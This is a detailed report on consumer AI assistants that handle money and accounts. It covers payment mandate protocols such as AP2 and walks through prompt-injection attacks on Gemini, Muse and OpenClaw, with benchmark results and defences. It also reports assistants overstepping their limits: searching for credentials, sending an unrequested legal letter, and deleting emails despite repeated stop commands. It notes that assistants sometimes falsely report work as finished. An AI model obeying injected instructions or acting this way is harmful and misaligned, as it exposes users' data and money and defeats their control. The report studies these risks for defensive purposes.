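American law has not settled whether customers have a right to share their bank data with an assistant. Section 1033 of a 2010 financial reform law covers consumers' access to their own financial records. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule to implement it. The rule required banks to share account data, free of charge and through connections built for software, with consumers and the third parties they authorise. One of its aims was to move the industry away from password sharing.

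Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB issued the rule, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked its enforcement. The first deadline for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect, according to National Law Review. The CFPB began reconsidering the rule in August 2025. A year later, it sent a new proposal to the White House budget office for review. By early November 2026, it had not published a final rule.

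The CFPB still has to decide whether banks may charge for access to customer data and who counts as a consumer's authorised representative. The definition of a representative could determine whether an assistant's maker has any right to the data. The 2024 rule dealt with access to data, so it would not have required banks to carry out an assistant's transfers even if it had taken effect. If the new version allows high fees, restricted connections could become expensive for assistant makers, and more customers might go back to sharing their passwords.

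## The case for limited authority that can be proved afterwards

Payment networks, protocol designers and some researchers want limited permissions to become routine, such as a token that can pay only the electricity company. They would let an assistant buy things while its user is asleep or at work, as long as each purchase fits a mandate. The shop and the payment companies would check the mandate's limits before any money moves and keep signed records in case somebody disputes the purchase.

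Limited authority that can be proved afterwards would suit purchases that can't wait for approval, such as tickets that go on sale overnight. It would also give banks a record of what a customer authorised, which they now lack.

The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version dealt mainly with purchases that users approve on the spot. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, lets an assistant complete a purchase after its user has left, according to Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Mandate*. Work on the specification continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

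### How AP2 divides up a purchase

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that preventing indirect prompt injection is currently infeasible and tells developers to treat every assistant as a potential attacker. Ordinary software therefore has to carry out every check, even if a company uses a language model for the rest of its work.

The checks rely on digital signatures. A program signs a document by combining it with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has changed the document since.

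Besides the assistant, a purchase involves the shop, the shop's payment processor and a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's card details. The user reviews and approves everything on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls. The screen could be in the assistant's app, a separate wallet app or a browser.

AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. UCP, a companion standard for the wider shopping process, describes the first as one that "protects business" and the second as one that "protects funds". Separating them also gives the user some privacy. A shop that knew a customer would pay up to $120 might charge $119 for a $90 pair of shoes, but the spending limit is in the payment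 mandate, which the shop doesn't normally need to see.

An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the assistant has yet to choose, while a closed mandate authorises an exact basket at an exact price. A user who is present at checkout approves the closed mandates herself. If she plans to be away, she approves open mandates beforehand, and the assistant later signs closed mandates that must fit within them.

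### "Buy running shoes for under $120 by Friday"

Suppose a runner gives her assistant this instruction on Monday morning and then goes to work. The purchase would go as follows.

1. The assistant turns her sentence into limits. The total charge can't exceed $119.99, the shoes must be one of three models in her size, the seller must be one of two shops, and the payment must go through by the end of Friday.
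2. The trusted surface shows her these limits. She confirms them with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the assistant's public key, so another program can't use them.
3. On Wednesday, the assistant finds one of the models for $112 and puts it in a basket.
4. The shop signs a record of the basket, including the price.
5. The assistant signs the two closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's record, which stops anyone from attaching the payment to a different basket.
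6. The assistant sends the open and closed payment mandates to the runner's wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the limits, then releases a token to pay for this purchase.
7. The assistant passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the basket against its own record and the runner's limits, and asks its processor to take the payment. The processor checks the payment mandates again.
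8. The shop signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

If anything fails a check, the purchase stops and the assistant receives a signed error message. The limits catch some mistakes and miss others.

| What goes wrong | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes cost $129 | Blocked | The charge is over the limit |
| The shoes cost $115, but delivery brings the total to $124 | Blocked | The limit applies to the whole charge |
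| The assistant tries to pay on Saturday | Blocked | The time allowed for payment has ended |
| The assistant adds a pair of socks | Blocked | Socks are not on the list of goods |
| The assistant pays on Friday, but the shoes arrive on Tuesday | Allowed | AP2's standard limits don't cover delivery |
| The assistant lists the wrong shoes and buys them for $119 | Allowed | The purchase matches the list that the runner approved |
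| An approved shop sends fakes | Allowed | The shop's signature doesn't prove that the goods are genuine |

The delivery is late because "by Friday" is ambiguous. The runner may have meant that she needed the shoes for a race on Saturday, but the standard limit covers only the date of payment. Developers can add new kinds of limit, including one for delivery. Any company that doesn't recognise a limit must reject the purchase, so a delivery limit would be safe to use, but at first it would work only with the few shops that supported it.

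The wrong shoes get through because AP2 identifies goods by product code, and the assistant chooses the codes before the runner approves the mandate. If it confuses trail shoes with road shoes, the wrong code goes on the list and every later check accepts the wrong shoes. The runner could also miss a wrong size. In AP2's sample open mandate, the code for a pair of trainers includes "womens_9_0", but the title beside it gives only the name of the shoe. A developer could leave product codes out, but then anything the two shops sold for under $120 would pass. A shop that is unsure what the customer wants can ask her to come back and confirm, but it has little reason to risk losing the sale.

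A dishonest shop is a problem only if the runner's mandate allows purchases from it, so a short list of familiar sellers is good protection. The shop's signed record could also help her in a dispute, because the shop couldn't deny which shoes it had offered or at what price. But the record won't get her money back if the shop has disappeared.

AP2 is also weaker than it could be against duplicate orders. The software around the assistant's model must not sign a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has proof that the first one failed. Wallets and card networks may reject duplicates too, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the assistant's maker gets this wrong, the runner could pay for two pairs.

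### What a signature can't prove

The main objection to mandates is that a signature proves what the user authorised, but not that the assistant understood her. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all of a traveller's instructions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never said that the connection had to be possible, because nobody would think to. Users can't list every such condition in advance.

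Attackers can exploit the same weakness without forging anything. Aviv and colleagues point out that AP2 protects a transaction after signing, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that shape it beforehand. They identified 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight as high risk in at least one type of setup, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. In their view, valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. They also cite an earlier test of an AP2-style assistant, in which malicious content changed how it ranked products and made it leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

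Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. Their attacks show that the weaknesses are real, but not how often criminals would succeed against a commercial service with further defences. For the same reason, the claim that mandates work well in practice is untested.

AP2's designers reply that the assistant has to repeat back its interpretation of the user's request before she signs, so she can correct it. They argue that even if the assistant then chooses badly, the limits keep the worst result "strictly bounded".

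This reply is convincing about money. A hijacked assistant could waste the runner's $119.99, but it couldn't use her mandate to buy a $2,000 laptop. The reply is less convincing about whether the runner understands what she is approving, because it relies on her to notice the mistake. A mandate gives her only one request to read, which may help her concentrate, but she has to approve it before she can see the final basket. A spending limit also doesn't stop an assistant from leaking her address or medical history.

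The proof also depends on whose key signs for the user. Under AP2, the runner can have her own credential, perhaps from her bank, or the assistant's maker can sign for her after its app obtains her consent. The second arrangement is simpler, and AP2's sample mandates use it. But if the runner later says she never approved the purchase, the signature shows only that the maker recorded her approval, which is weak evidence when the dispute is with the maker.

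### The schemes from Mastercard, Visa, OpenAI and Stripe

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent closely resembles AP2. The user signs either a final purchase or a set of limits. If the user signs a set of limits, the assistant then signs two more records, one for the payment network and one for the shop. Each company sees only the details it needs for its own checks.

Visa's approach relies more on rules for companies. According to Goodwin, a company that offers payments by assistants must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep detailed records. Visa's rules and AP2 might give a shopper similar protection, but Visa can fine a company that breaks its rules, whereas AP2 is a technical standard with no enforcer of its own.

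OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol 13 days after AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned online analysis, describes it as a direct link between an assistant and a shop's checkout, with a Stripe token for the payment. The protocol appears to focus on completing a sale rather than proving what the user wanted. At a conference panel reported by Kahn (2026) in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Melissa Bridgeford, whose company makes shopping assistants, said OpenAI had since moved away from Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. She said the change had led Walmart and other early partners to pull out.

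*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports that most security research on payments by assistants has covered AP2 and x402, a protocol for payments over the web. A higher number of published flaws in AP2 is therefore not evidence that it is less safe than its competitors. Hu and Rong, whose work Aviv and colleagues cite, found that no protocol fully secured both the user's authorisation and accountability for the payment that follows.

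### Records that don't match

Even accurate records may not settle a dispute. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an assistant to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The assistant orders one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the shopper's account, the assistant's maker has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Nothing in these records connects the charge to the instruction.

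This can happen because the shopper may have given the assistant access to her account weeks earlier. Her access token still works at checkout, and the shop cannot tell that today she asked the assistant only to look, so it accepts the order.

Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference number, which every company involved would add to its records. The assistant's maker would turn the instruction into rules, such as "no purchase", show them to the user for approval and then sign them. The shop would check these rules before taking an order. All the companies would keep records in a form that reveals later changes, and the user would get a receipt in plain language. In the shirt example, she would learn from the receipt that the assistant had tried to check out and that the shop had blocked it.

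AP2 already does part of this. Its two mandates contain the same digital fingerprint, so an investigator can match the shop's record of the basket with the wallet's record of the payment. But the investigator has to obtain both records, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves open how long companies must keep them and how anyone can retrieve them. Neither mandate has to include the user's original words. If the assistant turned "by Friday" into the wrong limit, the words needed to show the error might be recorded only in the files of the company that made the assistant.

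AP2 would stop the shirt order if the shop required a mandate, because the shopper never signed one. A shop that also accepts ordinary logins and saved cards could still process the order. Mandates will protect users much better once shops can recognise assistants and refuse those without one.

American policymakers have taken up only part of the problem. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require assistants to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is also working on how assistants can prove their authority, but it has started with assistants that operate inside organisations and left consumer assistants for later.

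### A proposal to compensate users

A record can show that an assistant made a mistake, but it doesn't get the user's money back. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, two universities and two technology companies proposed a way to arrange compensation in advance. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) illustrates this need with an assistant that is asked to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it on an unauthorised bet. Better models make such failures rarer, but Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told Lichtenberg that a low probability of failure does not guarantee that it won't happen.

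The proposed Agentic Risk Standard borrows from industries that already expect some jobs to fail. Builders buy performance bonds, for example, and online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Andy, who wants to exchange $10 for another currency. His assistant finds an automated service that will do it for a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until the job is over.

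The $10 is harder to protect because the service needs it before anyone can see the result. An underwriter, which works like an insurer, assesses the job and offers to cover it for a premium of $0.20 if the service puts up $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium, the service deposits the collateral, and the system releases the $10. Afterwards, the service submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed agreement. If the exchange went well, the service collects its fee and its collateral. If the service lost the money in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back, the service may forfeit its collateral, and the underwriter pays his claim up to an agreed limit.

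To test the idea, Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs and calculated each premium as

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

where *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *M* is the money at risk, *D* is the collateral and *λ* is a markup for costs and profit. For a $10,000 exchange with $2,000 of collateral, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent markup, the premium would be $440. Few people would pay that, so cover would be affordable only for services that rarely fail.

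The simulated jobs had an average failure rate of 15 per cent. With no markup, users bought cover for about 45 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter became insolvent. With a 100 per cent markup, the underwriter stayed solvent, but users bought cover for only 13 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent. The underwriter did worst when it failed to spot risky jobs, and in the most extreme case it ended more than $67,000 in debt.

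These results show the trade-off between cheap cover and a solvent underwriter, but they don't predict what users would save. Hua and colleagues didn't base the failure rates on real services. The 61 per cent figure is also too optimistic, because the measure of users' losses leaves out their premiums and counts claims as paid even after the underwriter had run out of money.

Hua and colleagues see their standard as a complement to AP2, which would first establish that the assistant had permission. The compensation rules would then take effect. But the two together may still not help the runner who got the wrong shoes. In Andy's example, the policy covers failures by the service he hires, and the evaluator judges those failures against the signed agreement. If the runner's own assistant orders trail shoes and the shop sends trail shoes, the shop has kept its side of the agreement and she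 probably has no claim. To cover her, an underwriter would have to insure the assistant's understanding of her request, and someone would have to decide what she had meant.

Underwriters would also struggle to cover harm that has no obvious price. Hua and colleagues give defamation and loss of privacy as examples, so a user whose assistant sent a private email to the wrong person could not yet expect a payout under their scheme.

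## Whether outsiders can take over an assistant

An outsider who hijacks an assistant gains whatever authority the user has granted it, so how much users need mandates or read-only connections depends partly on how easy hijacking is. Supporters of read-only access and makers such as Meta agree that hijacking can happen but disagree about how well defences can contain it.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from text

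Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. If a customer enters a command to delete every record in the name field of a web form, a well-built database stores that text as a name. This works because the programmer wrote the real command in advance and left a slot in it that can hold only data.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any emails or web pages as one long sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give less weight to instructions in outside text. This makes the model more likely to ignore a hidden instruction, but doesn't guarantee that it will. An attacker can also write text that imitates the markers or looks like a message from one of the assistant's own tools.

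An assistant has to act on some requests from outsiders and refuse others, so developers can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in an email. If a parent asks an assistant to "sort out whatever the school needs", the useful part of the school's email is a set of instructions, such as returning a form by Friday. Which requests the assistant should act on depends on what the parent would want.

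### The 2025 attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that an attacker could hijack a widely used assistant with a calendar invitation. They tested three Google products built on Gemini models: the Gemini web app, the Gemini phone app and Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts.

In these products, a central model planned each task and passed parts of it to specialised components for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and the phone's other apps. Google had tried to contain attacks by allowing only the central model to start a component and by keeping each component's working text private. But every component sent its results back to the central model, and those results could include an attacker's text.

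A typical attack went as follows.

1. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions hidden in its title. To do this, the attacker needed only the victim's email address.
2. The victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what was on this week.
3. The calendar component fetched the events and returned their titles, including the attacker's text, to the central model.
4. Gemini answered the question. The hidden instructions called for a further action, but only after the victim gave a common reply such as "thanks".
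5. The victim thanked Gemini, and the central model started a different component and carried out the attacker's action.

The victim never had to click a link or open the invitation. The attack also got around Google's rule against components starting one another, because the central model started the second component.

| What the attacker achieved | Where the hidden text was | What carried out the action |
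|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech and investment spam | Calendar | Gemini's own reply |
| Deleted or added events | Calendar | Calendar |
| Opened windows, switched on a boiler and lights | Calendar | Google Home |
| Found the victim's approximate location, downloaded a file | Calendar | The phone's web browser |
| Streamed video of the victim | Calendar or Gmail | Zoom |
| Leaked the titles of six meetings | Calendar | The phone's web browser |
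| Leaked an email's subject line | Gmail | The phone's web browser |

Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios, but they didn't demonstrate all of them themselves. They argue that phishing and a self-spreading email worm would work by the same methods, and for lasting disinformation they cite someone else's earlier demonstration. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android. The videos show that the remaining attacks could succeed against real products, but not how often they would.

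A read-only assistant, which can't send messages or make payments, can still leak the private information it reads if it can open web pages. Gemini revealed the meeting titles by adding them to a web address and opening that address in the browser, which sent them to a server that logged every request. It didn't need permission to send email to do this.

A stricter calendar setting would have stopped some invitations from appearing automatically. Google let users choose to have invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they had responded by email. Nassi and colleagues point out that most people probably never change the default. A hostile former friend or a prying boss may also already count as a known sender.

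The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences and met the researchers by video on 6 March. In a June statement, Google said it had added classifiers that look for injected instructions, more confirmations for sensitive actions and stricter handling of web addresses, and had validated these defences in internal tests. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's live products.

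Nassi and colleagues also suggest that an assistant ask for approval whenever outside text leads it to start another component. It could also plan its response with and without the outside text, and ask the user what to do if the plans differ. In the home attack, Gemini would have opened the windows with the invitation but only said "you're welcome" without it. This comparison would help less with the parent's request about the school, because the correct action there also depends on the email.

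They estimate that several defences together would make such attacks "unlikely", because an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. They didn't test this estimate, so it is more useful for choosing defences to try than for predicting how well those defences would work.

### How often hidden instructions work

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often attacks on OpenClaw succeed, using a benchmark called PASB. They chose 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do serious damage, including 18 for wallets and transactions and 22 for email and other messages. In each trial, the assistant began a harmless task, and the result of its first step contained a hidden instruction to use one of these skills. The attack succeeded if the assistant then called it. All trials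 ran in an isolated environment, so no real money was at stake.

Without added defences, between 34 and 67 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the wording of the attack. Marking off the outside text with special characters roughly halved the rate. Surrounding the prompt with protective text worked better, cutting the rate to between 10.5 and 22 per cent.

The models tested were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024, so the figures probably overstate the risk for an assistant that runs on a newer model with more training against such attacks. The attacks worked more often on the Llama model than on the Qwen model, even though Llama has ten times as many parameters. This may be because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's.

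In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) covered the more everyday tasks of ordering food, getting help in shops and booking travel. They ran 750 tasks on each of seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall, between 25 and 60 per cent of attacks succeeded, but this range is a misleading measure of what an outsider could do, because many of the attacks relied on the attacker already being able to rewrite the assistant's memory, its tools' messages or its basic instructions.

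A stranger could much more plausibly attack through the assistant's surroundings, such as a product description on a shop's page. In food delivery, these attacks succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time on average, and 4.4 per cent once the researchers added a reminder of the safety rules. Some models had higher rates in the shop tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 16 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 14 per cent. In several of these cases, instructions hidden in a product description led the assistant to collect sensitive information about its user. In another case, false product details led an assistant to order food containing an allergen, even though it had recognised the user's allergy.

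Attacks worked much more often when the messages seemed to come from the models' own tools. Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed more than 80 per cent of the time when the attacker controlled those messages. The safety reminder also helped less against these attacks, which still succeeded 45.3 per cent of the time on average in food delivery. In one case, a forged message from the ordering tool caused an assistant to place an order without the user's confirmation.

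This trust may explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks, because PASB also put its hidden instructions in the results of a tool. In practice, the two positions overlap when a tool such as an inbox search returns text written largely by strangers. The rate may be closer to the lower figures if the developer clearly labels that text as a stranger's words, and closer to the higher ones if it is passed along as an ordinary tool result.

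Letting a model reason at length before acting did not reliably protect it from attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested four models with and without this reasoning. When attacks came through the surroundings, reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly safer in two kinds of task but raised Qwen-Plus's failure rate by 18 percentage points in food delivery. Reasoning usually made the models more vulnerable to forged tool messages, because they tended to come up with reasons to obey the messages.

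### A check before each action

Many attacks still work despite training and reminders, so some researchers add a separate check before every action. *SafeClaw-R* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenClaw by pairing each skill with a safety skill that must run first. The safety skill examines the intended action and its context, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for review.

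The team tested the system on 2,000 cases involving Gmail, Google Drive and related services. It made the correct decision in 95.2 per cent of cases, compared with 61.6 per cent for a simpler filter that looked for fixed patterns of text. For emails containing hidden instructions, the figures were 97.6 and 67.9 per cent. The simpler filter did badly because an attacker can phrase the same request in many different ways.

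These results are encouraging, but they measure how well the system sorted prepared cases, not how often an attacker would get through. A language model generated the cases and the researchers corrected the labels, so nobody was adapting attacks to exploit the system's failures. The check also relies on a language model, which outsiders may be able to manipulate. The weakest result, 78.8 per cent, came from attempts to flood people with email, where a plausible excuse such as a one-time announcement to alumni could lead the system to request a review instead of blocking the action.

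Wang, Xiao and colleagues also tested the system on 49 malicious skills that other researchers had found in public collections. It flagged 97.8 per cent of the dangerous patterns in these skills, but sent many to the user for review instead of blocking them. Of the patterns that would let an attacker run code on the user's computer, it blocked eight and referred 15 to the user. In those 15 cases, protection would depend on whether the user understood the warning.

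### Why a 1 per cent success rate can still matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At 1 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance within 10 attempts | Chance within 100 attempts |
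|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next. Real attacks often break this assumption. An assistant that ignores an email today will probably ignore an identical copy tomorrow, so sending the same email 100 times may achieve little. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed and write a better one could have a higher success rate than the figures in the table.

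An attacker can also send one email to many people. If 100,000 assistants read it and it works on 1 per cent of them, the attacker can expect to hijack about 1,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. Nassi and colleagues note that targeting more people takes almost no extra effort, since the attacker only has to send more invitations.

A hijacking rate in a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model, is hard to interpret unless readers know how many attempts each attacker had. A model that resists 99 per cent of single attempts might resist a much smaller share of attackers who can each try 100 times. Readers also need to know whether the tester could revise an attack after seeing it fail.

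A successful hijacking doesn't always cause a loss. PASB counted an attack as successful as soon as the assistant called the dangerous skill. If Muse were hijacked, the user would still have to approve a purchase, though perhaps not an email or a command to a home device.

### Flaws in the software around the model

An outsider may be able to take over an assistant without fooling the model. In February 2026, the firm Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw called ClawJacked. If a user visited a malicious website, code on the page could connect to the OpenClaw assistant running on the user's computer and guess its password at high speed. The code could then register itself as a trusted device and give the assistant orders. OpenClaw's developers quickly released a fix.

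Security researcher Patrick Wardle, founder of the non-profit Objective-See, found a different weakness in Muse's Mac app soon after its release in September 2026. An undocumented setting determined which server turned the user's spoken commands into text, and a malicious program on the Mac could change it to the attacker's server. The next time the user dictated a command, the app would send that server the recording and a token for the user's Muse account. With the token, the attacker could give Muse orders and use every app connected to it, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*.

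Meta removed the ability to change the server. Meta vice-president David Singleton stressed that the attack was local, meaning that malicious code had to be on the Mac already, according to Punto Informatico's *Vulnerabilità 0-day trasforma Meta Muse in una backdoor*. The attacker also needed a victim who used dictation, and the attack could do more damage if the victim had connected many apps.

Still, the first step might not be very hard. Wardle found that tricking a user into running a single command could be enough, according to Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a big hit*. Malicious software would then normally need its own access to the camera, files and accounts, but here it could use the access the owner had already given Muse. Wardle demonstrated this by making Muse take photographs and write files.

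Researchers from NebuSec got further, starting from a web page. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes how they used a flaw in the browser software Muse uses to create PDFs. When Muse exported their specially made page to PDF, the page ran code inside the runtime cell where the assistant works. They then exploited a weakness in Sentinel, the program that checks outgoing traffic, to send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also change those memories, which might affect how Muse handled later requests.

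Finally, NebuSec used flaws in the Linux operating system to break out of the runtime cell and take full control of the user's virtual machine. This gave the researchers access to login credentials that Muse itself can't read, and let them bypass Sentinel altogether. They didn't show that they could reach other users' machines, and Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published its findings.

To exploit another flaw, an attacker had to persuade a user to give Muse a link to a malicious page, and the user then had to press "allow" on a prompt that included a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The attacker could then reach the user's virtual machine and the emails and files on it. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* cited an internal document in which Meta first rated the incident SEV-2,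 its rating for problems with significant impact. Meta later lowered the rating, saying it had categorised the flaw wrongly, and made the warning more prominent.

Meta has published some findings from its reward scheme. By 2 November, it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One researcher received $90,000 for a web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the assistant to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. The page exploited the same trust in tool messages that *Risky-Bench* measured, but in a product people were using. Another researcher received $90,000 for text that got past the filter meant to hide one-time codes in email.

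Meta says its classifiers now detect the fake browsing messages and 100 variations of them. Its disclosure includes no independent check of this, and eWEEK notes that it also gives no false alarm rate. A classifier could catch every variation by being so broad that it also flags many harmless pages. Attackers could also write variations that aren't among the 100.

Meta's engineers rushed to fix flaws in Muse's isolation before the launch. At least one flaw might have let an ordinary user reach Meta's confidential internal databases, according to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, which summarises 404 Media's reporting. An unnamed source at the company said many senior engineers believed a major data breach was inevitable. This is one insider's account of colleagues' opinions, but it shows that not everyone at Meta shared the confidence of its public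 statements.

Once a company finds a software flaw like Wardle's, it can usually remove it completely, and for a cloud service like Muse it can often do so for everyone at once. By contrast, classifiers and training only make indirect prompt injection less likely to work. But new features bring new software flaws, so a company that fixes them quickly may still have others.

### What is known about real attacks

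Researchers carried out the attacks on Gemini and Muse described here and reported them to the companies. NebuSec worked in a contained environment, and TechRadar found no reports that criminals had used the same flaws. This fits the makers' view that serious hijackings are rare, although Muse had been available for only about two months when Meta published its November figures.

The lack of reported victims is fairly weak evidence that hijackings are rare, because a hijacked assistant uses its owner's accounts. A person who finds a strange email in her sent folder may think the assistant misunderstood her. If the assistant only leaked information, as in the Gemini attack on meeting titles, she may never notice. The company that runs the assistant may also struggle to tell a hijacking from an unusual request.

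There is clearer evidence that people are trying to take over assistants. The malicious skills in the *SafeClaw-R* test came from a collection of 157 that researchers had confirmed in public sources. One person or group had produced a disproportionate share of them from templates. Many were presented as ordinary tools. Wang, Xiao and colleagues illustrate this technique with a calculator skill that does sums correctly while secretly connecting the user's computer to an attacker. The collection shows that attackers publish such skills, but not how many people installed them or what they lost.

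### A test that could settle the dispute

The most useful test would have independent attackers target a finished product, with its current model and the settings that most customers use. The attackers could revise their methods after each failure, up to a stated number of attempts. The testers would count completed harms, such as an email sent or a door unlocked, and record separately how often the model obeyed a hidden instruction but another safeguard stopped the resulting action. They would also need to measure how often the defences blocked legitimate tasks, since an assistant could prevent every attack by refusing every request.

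Such a test would have to be large. *Risky-Bench* used 50 tasks for each kind of attack in each setting. If a model resisted all 50 attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 independent attacks, all of which failed.

Companies could add evidence from everyday use by publishing the number of confirmed hijackings per million users each month and explaining how they looked for them. A low number would mean little if a company counted only the cases users reported.

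If skilled attackers failed thousands of times to hijack an assistant in its normal settings, banks and others who favour read-only access would have a much weaker argument about hijacking, though they could still point to ordinary mistakes. If attackers regularly got the model to propose harmful actions but users rejected nearly all of them when asked for approval, the makers' case would depend on users continuing to read what they approve. If emails or home commands often went through without approval, companies would have good reason to stop offering lasting permission for them.

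## Whether assistants keep to instructions, and whether approvals catch the lapses

Even without outside interference, an assistant can cause harm by responding to a reasonable request with something the user didn't want. Makers such as Meta rely on users to catch serious errors at the approval step, so the safety of their assistants depends on how often the assistants stray from instructions and how often users notice in time.

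### How an assistant strays without an attacker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its AI systems. It distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the assistant understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges what an action will affect. The log covers programming, but personal assistants go wrong in similar ways.

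Some errors begin with a vague request. A Claude Code user typed "cancel my job", and the assistant picked the running job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Muse made a similar guess for Shalini Dinesh, the Austin mother who used it to organise a paintball party. It merged two invited children into one guest because they had the same first name, according to Mint.

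An assistant may also interpret a permission too broadly. When Claude Code hit a login error during a task, it searched the computer for other credentials, which the owner might have meant for other uses. OpenClaw can run on a schedule and act without a new request. One user found that it had written and sent a legal rebuttal to his insurance company. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* reports that the letter happened to help him.

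During a long task, an assistant can stop following an instruction that it followed at the start. It can also mislead its user by reporting a job as finished when a step is missing, or by staying silent after it has stopped working. Muse's guest list, for example, showed one child coming instead of two, and Dinesh found the error only because she checked the list herself.

Requiring approval lets the user stop a wrong deletion, because the assistant has to propose it first, but approvals can't correct a false report or restart a job that has stopped without notice, because neither produces a request to approve.

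### How OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails

In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from Summer Yue's main inbox, according to TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026). Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her job is to make AI systems do what people intend.

Yue tested OpenClaw for weeks on what she called her "toy inbox", where it behaved well, and then connected it to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

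A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software compresses the earlier text so the assistant can continue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls this step context compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, during which OpenClaw lost her original instruction.

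This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits her earlier results. Her small test inbox probably never filled the context window, so weeks of successful tests would not have covered the step that failed.

Yue's screenshot shows OpenClaw running a command to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm, she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the deletions continued. She couldn't stop them from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting OpenClaw and shut down its processes.

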